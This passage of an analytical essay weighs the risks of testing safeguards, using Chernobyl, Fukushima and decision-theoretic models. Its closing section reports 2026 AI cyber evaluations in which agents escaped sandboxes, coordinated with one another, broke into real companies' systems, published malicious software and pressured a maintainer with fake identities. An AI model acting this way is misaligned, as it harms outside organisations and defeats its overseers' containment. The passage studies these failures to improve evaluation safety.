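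The IAEA's advisers thought steam that formed as the water flow fell had probably contributed to the accident. They still harshly criticized the staff for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was far from its planned condition. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who oversaw the test, also disputed parts of the revised account. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the idea that the high coolant flow had brought the incoming water closer to boiling.

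A 1983 experiment at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania, had already found the fault in the rods. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but he didn't make them. In terms of the decision rule, the experiment detected the defect, but the repair probability $r$ turned out to be zero. The repair wasn't difficult. Within six weeks of the accident, the designers announced measures that included placing extra absorbers in the core and fitting a new upper stop that kept most rods 1.2 metres inside the core.

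The commission describes how a similar explosion could have happened without a test, if the reactor had been shut down after an automatic power cut from full power and an hour of xenon build-up. The harm of the test is therefore only the extra chance of disaster it added. That extra chance was surely large that night, so skipping the test would have been better. Testing the turbine before Unit 4 entered service might still have been worthwhile. The fuel would have been fresh, so boiling would have slowed the reaction, although the rods would have had the same fault.

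### The equal-catastrophe rule

The turbine was there to protect the reactor core, and the test destroyed the core. Suppose that the only harm a test can do is to cause the same loss $L$ that the safeguard prevents, and call the chance of this $p$. The harm of the test is then $H = pL$. If there are no false alarms, the basic decision rule becomes $qdsrL > pL$. The loss cancels, so the test is worth doing only if

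$$p \;<\; q\,d\,s\,r$$

Suppose a safeguard has a 5 per cent chance of a defect, a test detects 80 per cent of defects, the chance of an emergency before the next check is 1 per cent, and the chance of repair in time is 90 per cent. The test then has a 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00036 chance of preventing a disaster, or about 1 in 2,800. If it causes the disaster more often than that, it does more harm than good, whether the loss is one life or a whole city.

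When the only danger is that a test will disable the safeguard without anyone noticing, the chance of an emergency, $s$, also cancels. It doesn't cancel here, because the test can cause the disaster without any emergency. The test therefore has to be safer when emergencies are rarer.

For a test that nobody plans to repeat, such as Chernobyl's turbine test, $s$ covers the whole period in which people will rely on the result. We can estimate roughly how safe that test needed to be by assuming some numbers. The failure in 1982 was good reason to doubt the equipment, so let $q$ be 0.5. Suppose that a burst pipe and a total loss of power would coincide once in 100,000 years of operation, and that the reactor had 30 years left to run. With $d$ and $r$ as before, the limit is about 1 in 9,300. If ten reactors of the same design could rely on a single trial, the limit would rise tenfold to about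 1 in 930. Testing once, in the safest conditions available, is therefore much easier to justify than testing each reactor separately.

### What three harmless trials prove

By April 1986 there had been three trials and no disaster. If each trial has the same independent chance $p$ of disaster, the chance that $n$ trials all end safely is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

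$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With three trials, the bound is 63 per cent. For larger numbers of trials, n, it is close to $3/n$, so 100 harmless trials leave a bound of about 3 per cent. No engineer would have put the danger at Chernobyl anywhere near 63 per cent, but any such confidence had to come from understanding the reactor, since the three successes added very little to it.

Bringing the bound down to 1 in 2,800 would take about 8,300 harmless trials. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 2,800, that many trials would cause about three disasters on average. Repeating the test is therefore not a practical way to show that it is safe enough.

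The calculation also assumes that the trials are alike. The slowing turbine drove one main pump on each side of the reactor in 1982 and 1984, but two on each side in 1985 and 1986. The 1986 plan called for 700 MW, but the operators ran the test at 200 MW with far too few rods in the core. There may well have been no earlier trials in those conditions, in which case the bound is 100 per cent.

Smaller accidents can reveal more about a risk than a record without disasters. In 1975 a fuel channel failed in an RBMK reactor near Leningrad, which some experts later saw as a forerunner of Chernobyl. After the failure, the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Soviet nuclear laboratory, called for an additional, faster emergency shutdown system. The commission set up after the accident recommended further calculations to check whether the existing system was adequate. The operators at Chernobyl never learned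 what had caused the Leningrad accident.

### When safety rests on an argument

If trials can't show that the chance of disaster is low enough, the case for a test must rest on an argument, such as a calculation or a claim that the emergency shutdown will work. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument of this kind gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let $u$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, and let $p_{\text{sound}}$ and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ be the chances of disaster if it is sound and if it is flawed. The full chance of disaster is then

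$$p = (1-u)\,p_{\text{sound}} + u\,p_{\text{flawed}}$$

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which raises the estimate about a thousandfold and accounts for nearly all of it.

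One flawed argument in a thousand is an optimistic figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. They calculate from hospital studies that 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The American designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They got 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

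Another of their examples is a clean record with an enormous number of trials. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists argued that it couldn't destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the universe without visible harm. By the $3/n$ rule, so many harmless collisions would make the danger tiny. But in 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

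The weak point of the formula is $p_{\text{flawed}}$, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to measure. A mistake in a safety report leaves readers with whatever they would have believed without the report, and doesn't by itself make a disaster likely. Ord and colleagues use this to answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. No known mechanism connects a falling pencil with the end of the world, so dropping the pencil is no more likely to cause that than holding on to it. There was a mechanism at Chernobyl, where the operators trusted the emergency button to stop the reaction in any condition. When that turned out to be false, nothing else could prevent the explosion.

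Allowing for mistakes doesn't always change the decision. A risk of one in a million is still acceptable when the limit is 1 in 2,800. But suppose the safety analysis has one chance in a hundred of being wrong, and a wrong analysis would leave one chance in ten of disaster. The risk is then at least 1 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit however small the figure in the analysis. The probability of the emergency that the safeguard is for needs the same correction, since a calculation that shows the emergency to be almost impossible may also be wrong. A higher $s$ makes testing more worthwhile, so anyone who corrects only the risk of the test will test too little.

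Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would cause a black-hole disaster. No chain of reasoning justifies that much confidence, but the safety analysis he had written with Steven Giddings used three arguments. First, any black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if black holes did last, they would have to lose their electric charge to be dangerous on Earth without already having shown up in nature, and current physics makes that unlikely. Third, if they did lose their charge, dangerous black holes would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Three fully independent arguments, each with a one in a hundred chance of being flawed, would all fail together one time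 in a million. Arguments that share the same physics are never fully independent, so the real improvement is smaller.

### Losses with a heavy tail

The calculations so far treat the loss $L$ as a single number. Real accidents vary in size, so the rule needs their average loss, and that average may come mostly from accidents too rare to have happened yet. Statisticians call this a heavy tail. The usual model is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is 1 unit, the chance that an accident costs more than $x$ units is

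$$P(\text{loss} > x) = x^{-a}$$

The number $a$ is the tail exponent, and a lower value means a heavier tail. Losses a hundred times larger are 10,000 times rarer when $a$ is 2, but only ten times rarer when $a$ is 0.5.

No accident can cost more than there is to lose, so suppose that losses stop at a cap of $M$ units. The average loss is then

$$1 + \int_1^M x^{-a}\,dx$$

The table compares the average with the median, which half of all accidents exceed. All figures are multiples of the smallest loss.

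| Tail exponent | Median loss | Average with a cap of 1 million | Average with a cap of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

With an exponent of 0.5 and a cap of 1 million, the average is 500 times the median. One accident in a thousand reaches the cap, and these accidents account for half of the average. Someone who studied 100 accidents would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing none of them, and would probably greatly underestimate how harmful accidents are on average. Raising the cap raises the average tenfold, although it changes the outcome of only one accident in a thousand.

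### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Without a cap, the averages for exponents of 1 and 0.5 would be infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that something similar can happen even when outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails. His proof, called the "dismal theorem", is in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009).

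The argument starts from uncertainty about the width of the curve, which forecasters must estimate from past observations. The true width could always be greater than the estimate, so a forecast that allows for every possible width has a heavier tail than any single bell curve. More data make this tail thinner, but with any finite number of observations, the probability of more extreme outcomes still falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman measures outcomes by the logarithm of consumption, and on that scale the harm of each further step towards destitution grows exponentially. The harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected harm has no limit.

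Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor below which consumption can't fall, and ties the floor to the value people place on the survival of civilisation. The floor is about 1 per cent of present consumption if that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, and about 0.1 per cent if it is 1,000 times. Nobody knows which figure is right, and the result depends heavily on the choice.

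Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs special conditions, and concluded that it doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) used a simpler version to show that a heavy tail alone doesn't make the expected harm infinite. The result also depends on risk aversion, which here means how sharply the harm grows as people approach having nothing. With a tail parameter of 1.5 and risk aversion of 2.5, the expected harm is finite. It becomes infinite with a heavier tail (a parameter of 1) and risk aversion of 3.5.

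Nordhaus also objected to treating the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. On that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were $10^{-1,000,000}$. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on judging catastrophic risks, discusses the same worry, usually called Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, a large enough possible harm seems to rule out almost any action.

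This objection removes the infinity but leaves much of Weitzman's argument unanswered. He had conceded that an analyst can easily replace the infinity with a finite number, but he complained that the number would depend on a cap nobody knows how to set. The bottom row of the table has the same problem. However, Weitzman limited his claim to the few situations with potentially unlimited losses, such as climate change. The damage from a reactor test is enormous but bounded, so Nordhaus's milder category of "weak tail dominance" fits it better. In such cases, rare disasters strongly affect the result, but the calculation still gives a finite answer.

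### When both sides have heavy tails

Skipping a test can also end in disaster, so a heavy tail may appear on both sides of the decision. Let $M_t$ be the average loss from an accident that the test causes, and $M_e$ the average loss when the safeguard fails in an emergency. The limit on the chance of an accident becomes

$$p \;<\; q\,d\,s\,r \times \frac{M_e}{M_t}$$

If both kinds of accident have the same exponent and cap, the two averages are equal and the equal-catastrophe rule still holds, however heavy the tails are. This was roughly the case at Chernobyl, where both accidents would have struck the same core. The Soviet commission cites a calculation that a large coolant leak could have caused an equally serious accident, given the reactor's condition just before the test.

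If the exponents differ, the heavier tail dominates. Suppose accidents during the test have an exponent of 0.5 and failures in an emergency have an exponent of 1, with both capped at 1 million units. The limit then falls from 1 in 2,800 to about 1 in 375,000. Swapping the exponents raises it to about 1 in 21. A higher cap would push these limits further apart.

A possible catastrophe is therefore a reason to avoid a test only if the test adds more to the expected loss from that catastrophe than it removes. Testing is most likely to have a heavier tail than not testing when its effects can spread beyond the equipment being tested, as in the 2026 AI cyber evaluations that reached real systems. Disasters that the test can neither cause nor help prevent are irrelevant to the decision. Nordhaus similarly argues that if no policy could stop the very worst asteroid impacts, they wouldn't affect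 the choice of policy, even if they made up most of the expected loss.

### Losing the tester

The cap is much lower when a test can destroy only the machine that carries it out. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) simulates robots that map hidden hazards on a 15-by-15 grid. A robot examines a square by entering it. If a hazard destroys the robot there, it cannot examine the rest of its planned path.

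In one illustrative run, a planner designed to gather the most information sent its robot along a risky path with eight planned observations, and the robot failed after making one. A second planner, which also accounted for risk, chose a safer path, and its robot made all eight observations.

The averages are less extreme. In the main set of simulations, each planner sent out robots 40 times per run, starting again from base after every loss. The table shows the average results per run for three planners. Information is the reduction in uncertainty about the map, measured in the standard units of information theory.

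| Planner | Information gained | Robots lost |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the most information | 41.7 | 21.2 |
| Subtracts a penalty for risk | 38.9 | 16.2 |
| Refuses any path above a strict risk limit | 8.2 | 10.0 |

The planner that ignored risk still gathered the most information, but it lost five more robots to gather the extra 7 per cent. Whether the extra information is worth that loss depends on the price of a robot. The strictest planner did badly even by its own standard, gaining only 0.8 units of information per robot lost, compared with 2.4 for the planner with a moderate penalty, because most of its losses came from ordinary breakdowns unrelated to the hazards.

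The results also depend on a steady supply of robots. With only one robot, the first failure would end the mapping, and the planner that ignored risk might well gather the least information.

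## Fukushima's isolation condensers: the cost of not testing

A lack of practice was part of the trouble at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, whereas at Chernobyl a test destroyed a reactor. On 11 March 2011 the operators of Fukushima's Unit 1 had to rely on a cooling system called an isolation condenser. The Japanese government's investigation committee found that none of them had run it before that day, though it is less certain when it had last run at all. The condenser stopped after a tsunami cut the plant's power. The operators took about three hours to realise it had stopped, and the plant's emergency centre took more than eight.

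### Cooling without pumps

An isolation condenser is a tank of water with tubes running through it. Steam rises from the reactor into the tubes, condenses there and flows back down by gravity, while the water in the tank boils and its steam escapes outdoors. The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists it among the systems that can remove heat without alternating current (AC), which the grid and the diesels supply. Only some early boiling water reactors have one. *Isolation Condenser System Reliability, 1987-1993* (Grant, Poloski and colleagues, 1996) describes a typical American design that can carry away 3 per cent of the reactor's full power, which equals the heat the fuel still gives off five minutes after shutdown. A single closed valve on the return pipe keeps the system on standby, and opening it starts the cooling.

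The pipes carry reactor steam out of the containment, so a break in one could release radioactivity. Each of Unit 1's two condensers therefore had four valves, two inside the containment and two outside, and a circuit that closed all four if it detected a break. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), which drew on the Japanese government and parliamentary investigations, explains what went wrong. The circuit ran on direct current (DC), the kind that batteries supply. If it lost that power, it signalled all four valves to close, as it would for a broken pipe.

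The valves also needed power to move, DC for the outer pair and AC for the inner pair, and they took 20 to 30 seconds to close, so the outcome depended on which supply failed first. At Unit 1 the detection circuit apparently lost power while there was still enough AC to close the inner valves most of the way. Nobody could reach those valves, and reopening them required AC. Unit 2 had a different cooling system, driven by a steam turbine. Its valves seem to have lost power before the circuit could close them, and the system kept cooling the reactor for almost three days.

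### What people believed that evening

The condensers did run that afternoon, before the tsunami. *Status of heat removal in the isolation condenser at Unit-1*, a simulation by the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), includes a log of their use. Both started automatically at 14:52, six minutes after the earthquake. The operators stopped them at 15:03 because the reactor was cooling too fast, then ran condenser A alone three times, for two minutes each, to control the pressure. They last stopped it at 15:34, and the power failed three minutes later.

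When the control room lost its lights, gauges and controls, the operators and most of the executives in the emergency centre at first assumed that the condenser was working. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) says they thought it would probably keep going because "it does not require a power supply." The cooling needed no power, but the valves did. Many of the executives didn't know in detail how the condenser worked, and the people who did were busy elsewhere.

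The evidence from outside was unclear. At 16:44 staff reported steam coming from the condenser's pipe on the reactor building wall, which the centre took as a good sign. Others said they had seen almost none, and nobody took a photograph. At about the same time, a water gauge briefly started working again and showed the reactor's water level falling. Engineers calculated that the water would drop to the top of the fuel at around 18:00, but the centre didn't fully share this information.

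Some DC power returned at about 18:00, and indicator lamps showed that condenser A's outer valves were shut. At 18:18 the operators opened them, hoping that the inner valves had not closed completely. They heard steam and saw a plume, but it soon died away, and at 18:25 they closed the return valve again. TEPCO says they feared emptying the condenser's tank, while the National Research Council calls the reason unclear. The tank was still 65 per cent full when staff checked it that October; its normal level is 80 per cent.

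By about 18:30 the operators were convinced that the condenser was not working. The emergency centre had heard that the operators opened the valves but not that they closed one again, and a faulty gauge later showed the fuel still under water. The centre's staff did not fully understand until 23:50 that Unit 1 had lost its cooling. For part of the evening they thought Unit 2 was in more danger. They took several hours to answer a request for batteries that the operators needed to lower the pressure in Unit 1, possibly because they thought the condenser was still running.

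### American plants that ran theirs

Grant and colleagues reviewed the 1987 to 1993 records of the five American plants with isolation condensers. The operating rules they checked required a full-flow test about once every five years. The condensers started 35 times in real events over about 25 years of combined plant operation, so on average American crews saw theirs work more often in real events than in tests.

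In two of those 35 events the condenser failed to operate. Both times the valves had closed although no pipe had broken, and the operators restarted the condenser without repairs. They also recovered without repairs from a third failure, in the supply of fresh water to the tank. In the plants' risk models, false closures were unimportant and the main weakness was a return valve that failed to open. Yet the isolation circuit accounted for eight of the 12 failures from all sources.

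An American report had thus identified the circuit as the weak point 15 years before the tsunami, although the false closures it described came mainly from false flow signals and staff errors, not from a loss of power. Some of the errors happened during tests or while staff were returning the system to standby afterwards, so the tests did some harm too. The five-yearly tests did not reveal the problem, because the condenser passed the only three that Grant and colleagues could count.

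### Which lesson would have mattered

A live test at Unit 1 could have proved that the hardware worked, but it would have made no difference, because the operators got the same proof on the afternoon of the accident. Condenser A ran for 17 minutes in all, and its tank warmed up about as much as TEPCO's simulation predicts.

A test could also have shown people what a working condenser looks and sounds like. Someone who had watched a full discharge of steam might have realised at 16:44 that a faint one meant trouble. The emergency centre would then have understood the situation seven hours earlier. Staff could have learned this without a test at Unit 1, by watching a condenser run at another plant or a recording of one.

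The most useful thing to learn was that the valves would close when the control circuit lost power. An ordinary live test would not have revealed this, because the power stays on throughout. Engineers would have had to cut the circuit's supply on purpose, or trace the logic on a wiring diagram, which carries no risk at all. With years to spare, they could have changed the design so that the inner valves stayed open in a power failure. The operators could then have started the condenser with a battery for the outer valves. (The change would have had a price, since a pipe that broke during a power failure would have gone on leaking.)

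How much any of this would have helped is open to dispute. TEPCO simulated what would have happened if condenser A had started properly at 18:18 and kept running. In the simulation, the reactor vessel was damaged later, but the accident took much the same course. The water had already fallen to the top of the fuel, and a condenser can remove heat but can't add water. As the fuel overheated, it reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which blocked the condenser's tubes by about 19:05.

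That result suits TEPCO, since it implies that the operators' decision to close the valve at 18:25 hardly mattered. The result seems physically reasonable, but it applies only to a condenser started at 18:18, nearly three hours after the power failed. A condenser restarted at 16:00, while the fuel was still covered, would have had a much better chance.

If the operators could not have recovered the condenser, their other option was to pump water into the reactor. According to the National Research Council's account, preparing the diesel-driven fire pump took from about 17:10 to 20:50. If the staff had started when the power failed at 15:37 and worked at the same pace, they would have finished at about 19:15. TEPCO puts the start of core damage at about 18:50, and the reactor's pressure would still have been too high for the pump. So even if the operators had recognized immediately that the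 condenser was not working, they probably could not have saved the core. But fresh water injection did not begin until 05:46 the next morning, and much of the water never reached the reactor. Starting earlier might have reduced the damage and delayed or prevented the hydrogen explosion at Unit 1, which injured five workers and damaged power cables meant for Unit 3.

Nobody has shown that not testing Unit 1's isolation condensers led to the loss of the reactor. Units 2 and 3 had no isolation condensers, and their cores melted too. The National Research Council puts the failure to protect the plant from flooding first among the accident's causes. Not testing the condensers was still a mistake, because the staff lost hours to a false belief that experience could have corrected.

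### A test also trains people

The basic decision rule credits a test only with finding defects that someone then repairs. Let $k$ be the amount by which a test lowers the chance that the crew mishandles an emergency, for example by failing to notice that the safeguard has stopped. If that mistake leads to the same loss $L$, the rule becomes approximately

$$q\,d\,s\,r\,L + k\,s\,L \;>\; H + (1-q)\,f\,C$$

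The new term doesn't contain $r$. A test can therefore be worth doing even when nobody could repair a defect in time, as long as people learn something from it that they will need in the emergency.

The American records give a rough upper limit for $k$. Grant and colleagues estimate that a condenser fails 10 per cent of the time if nobody intervenes and 2 per cent of the time if the operators can restart it, so skilled intervention reduces the failure rate by up to eight percentage points. The estimate rests on only three failures, and those crews had working lights and gauges. A test that gives the crew no new experience has a $k$ of zero, and these crews may have learned most of their skill from simulators and real events.

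### The chance of a defect grows

The rule also treats $q$ as fixed, but the chance of a defect usually rises the longer a safeguard goes unchecked. Seals harden, valves stick, and the people who knew the system retire. The best test interval for a reactor's standby equipment depends on how fast this chance rises over weeks or months. Over decades, the rise can reverse the decision about whether to test at all.

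Suppose the chance of a defect is 1 per cent in the first year after a test, 2 per cent in the second, and so on up to 20 per cent in the twentieth. Here $s$ is the chance of an emergency in a year. The test is ten times as harmful as in the fire extinguisher example ($H = 5$), and the other values are the same. The table leaves out any training value.

| Year since last test | Chance of a defect | Harm the test prevents | Harm it does, with false alarms | Net benefit |
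|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.45 | 5.50 | −5.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 4.50 | 5.45 | −1.0 |
| 13 | 13% | 5.85 | 5.44 | +0.4 |
| 20 | 20% | 9.00 | 5.40 | +3.6 |

An owner who does this calculation in the first year will rightly decide not to test, but if she never repeats it, her decision will be wrong from the thirteenth year on. Training can make the test worth doing much sooner, from the fourth year if $k$ is at its upper limit of 0.08.

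The thirteenth year is too late to test, even if testing has no training value. The table includes only the harm prevented in the year after the test, but a test that resets the chance of a defect to 1 per cent also lowers it in later years. If we ignore the few defects that a test misses, the average yearly loss, including the harm from testing, is about 2.6 with a test every five years, 3.7 with one every 12 years and 5.5 with one every 20.

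The steady rise is an assumption that needs evidence in each case. Grant and colleagues found no significant link between a plant's age and the reliability of its condensers. But those plants ran their condensers regularly, so the result is weak evidence about a condenser that has stood idle for decades.

### When "too dangerous" is an excuse

Anyone who would rather not see a bad result can say that the test is too dangerous. A failed test may lead to expensive repairs, a shutdown or an awkward report to the regulator. Skipping the test lets the owner avoid these until an emergency comes, and if the safeguard then fails, the public bears much of the loss.

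TEPCO has described such a motive in its own staff. They believed that announcing newly discovered risks would lead regulators and local communities to demand excessive countermeasures, and might lead to long shutdowns. Because they assumed that a severe accident would not happen, training "had become a formality." There is no evidence that this motive explains why nobody on shift had practised with the condenser. The motive is clearer in the company's handling of the tsunami risk. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, when the plant's design allowed for less than 6. The company doubted the result, asked a professional society to review it in 2009, and had built no new defences by March 2011. Fear of a harmful test can't explain the delay, because a calculation can't wear out a pump or injure anyone.

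Some tests are too dangerous to run, so the argument against testing can be right even when the motive for making it is suspicious. But anyone who makes it should be able to say how the test would cause harm and how often similar tests have done so elsewhere. For an isolation condenser, the obvious comparison is the American plants that ran theirs every five years. Whoever makes the argument should also know when the last test was and how likely the safeguard is to have a defect by now.

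The rule shows how harmful a test would have to be to justify refusing it. In the twentieth year of the example, skipping the test makes sense only if $H$ is above 8.6. If a disaster counts as 1,000, that is equivalent to the test causing the disaster about once in 116 attempts. An owner who refuses the test should be willing to defend a figure like that, and if she can't, her objection is probably not about the danger of testing.

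What she does instead of testing also helps show whether her worry is honest. The cardiologists who doubted the test shock ran randomised trials and developed an X-ray score as a substitute. Someone honestly worried that a test is harmful should welcome a harmless substitute, such as studying the wiring diagram, and should set a date to review the decision. If she rejects the substitute too, an independent engineer should estimate both $q$ and $H$.

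## AI cyber evaluations that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face and had tried to keep them off the internet. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models had also targeted real systems during their tests. Developers run these tests to learn how dangerous a model would be before they release it. But a model that is better at hacking is also more dangerous to test, so a risk that testers reasonably accepted for one model can be too high for the next.

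### Why testers switch protections off

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In a cyber evaluation, the model usually works as an agent, running commands and using tools over many steps without a person directing each one. A common format is capture the flag, in which testers hide secret information on a machine in a simulated network and the agent has to break in and retrieve it.

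Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that developers use the results to design protections for the released model. One of the main protections is a classifier, a filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks prohibited activity such as writing malware. Testers switch the classifiers off because they would block the hacking the testers want to measure. With them on, testers would learn how well the filters work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

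In the decision rule, the safeguard is the set of protections planned for release, and it has a defect if those protections are too weak for what the model can do. The chance of a defect is $q$, and the chance that the evaluation reveals it is $d$. The repair probability $r$ is the chance that the developer then strengthens the protections or withholds the model. A demand occurs when a user, or the model itself, would do serious harm unless the protections worked.

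With the classifiers off, testers relied mainly on a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where the model should have been able to attack only practice targets. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

### OpenAI's tests and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research prototype carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, also took part. Both ran without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents got online by exploiting previously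 unknown software flaws.

From 8 July, agents that were supposed to work separately shared what they found and searched online for answers to their tasks, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that they also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

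Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July before anyone had connected it to OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its research systems. The next day, its staff connected the Hugging Face intrusion to the tests.

OpenAI had evidence that its containment was failing weeks before the break-in. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were online again a day later. The leaders responsible for security incidents did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

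Some of the missing protections could have been used without distorting the measurement. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff doesn't make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its other work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Impossible tasks also made the tests more dangerous. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Yet they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other. An impossible task can't reveal anything about a model's skill, so removing it reduces the harm of the test without weakening detection. But impossible tasks are hard to tell apart from very hard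 ones, which are worth keeping because the first model to solve one gives the clearest sign of a jump in ability.

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. All six involved environments from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models. Anthropic and Irregular thought the environments were sealed, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The models had their ordinary safety training but no classifiers or live monitoring. They were told they had no internet access, and they usually treated the systems they reached as part of a simulation.

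In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity.

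In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the earlier search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. In that incident, which took place in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but in September it also blamed the models' recklessness and biased reading of the evidence.

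OpenAI (2026) reports a similar case with the same evaluator. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that a model had exploited a real website during a test, again because the fictional target's name matched a real one. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models in its test internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks and switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

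In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure one of its maintainers, who refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. They relied on general network monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

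### Why the rates can't be compared

Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501, while AISI's 10 in 122 is about one in 12. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but the two organisations counted different things.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. AISI counted runs in which a model took any action outside the test's limits. The most serious of those actions failed, and few of AISI's ten runs, if any, would meet Anthropic's definition.

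The denominators differ as well. All 122 of AISI's runs had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 were runs in which Claude might have obtained it, and most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations aren't connected to the internet. If only 1,000 of those runs had been connected, the rate among them would have been six in 1,000. BTW Media points out that the runs also differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date, so 141,006 describes the scope of a review and can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The larger search gives a much lower rate, seven runs in 481 million or one in 69 million, because Anthropic searched more transcripts, not because Claude became safer.

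AISI's figure of one run in 12 isn't a general rate either. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds (21 per cent), compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier agents. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules.

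For the decision rule, the chance of an incident across a whole testing programme matters more than the chance in a single run, because developers run these tests many thousands of times. If Anthropic's first count of three incidents in 141,006 runs reflected a true and constant rate, a programme of 10,000 runs would have about a 19 per cent chance of at least one incident.

### How the harm grows with the ability

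A fire extinguisher doesn't get better at damaging itself, so an owner can estimate the harm of a test once and keep using the figure. In a cyber evaluation, the harm depends on what the testers are trying to measure. It can be broken into three parts:

$$H = b\,v\,M_t$$

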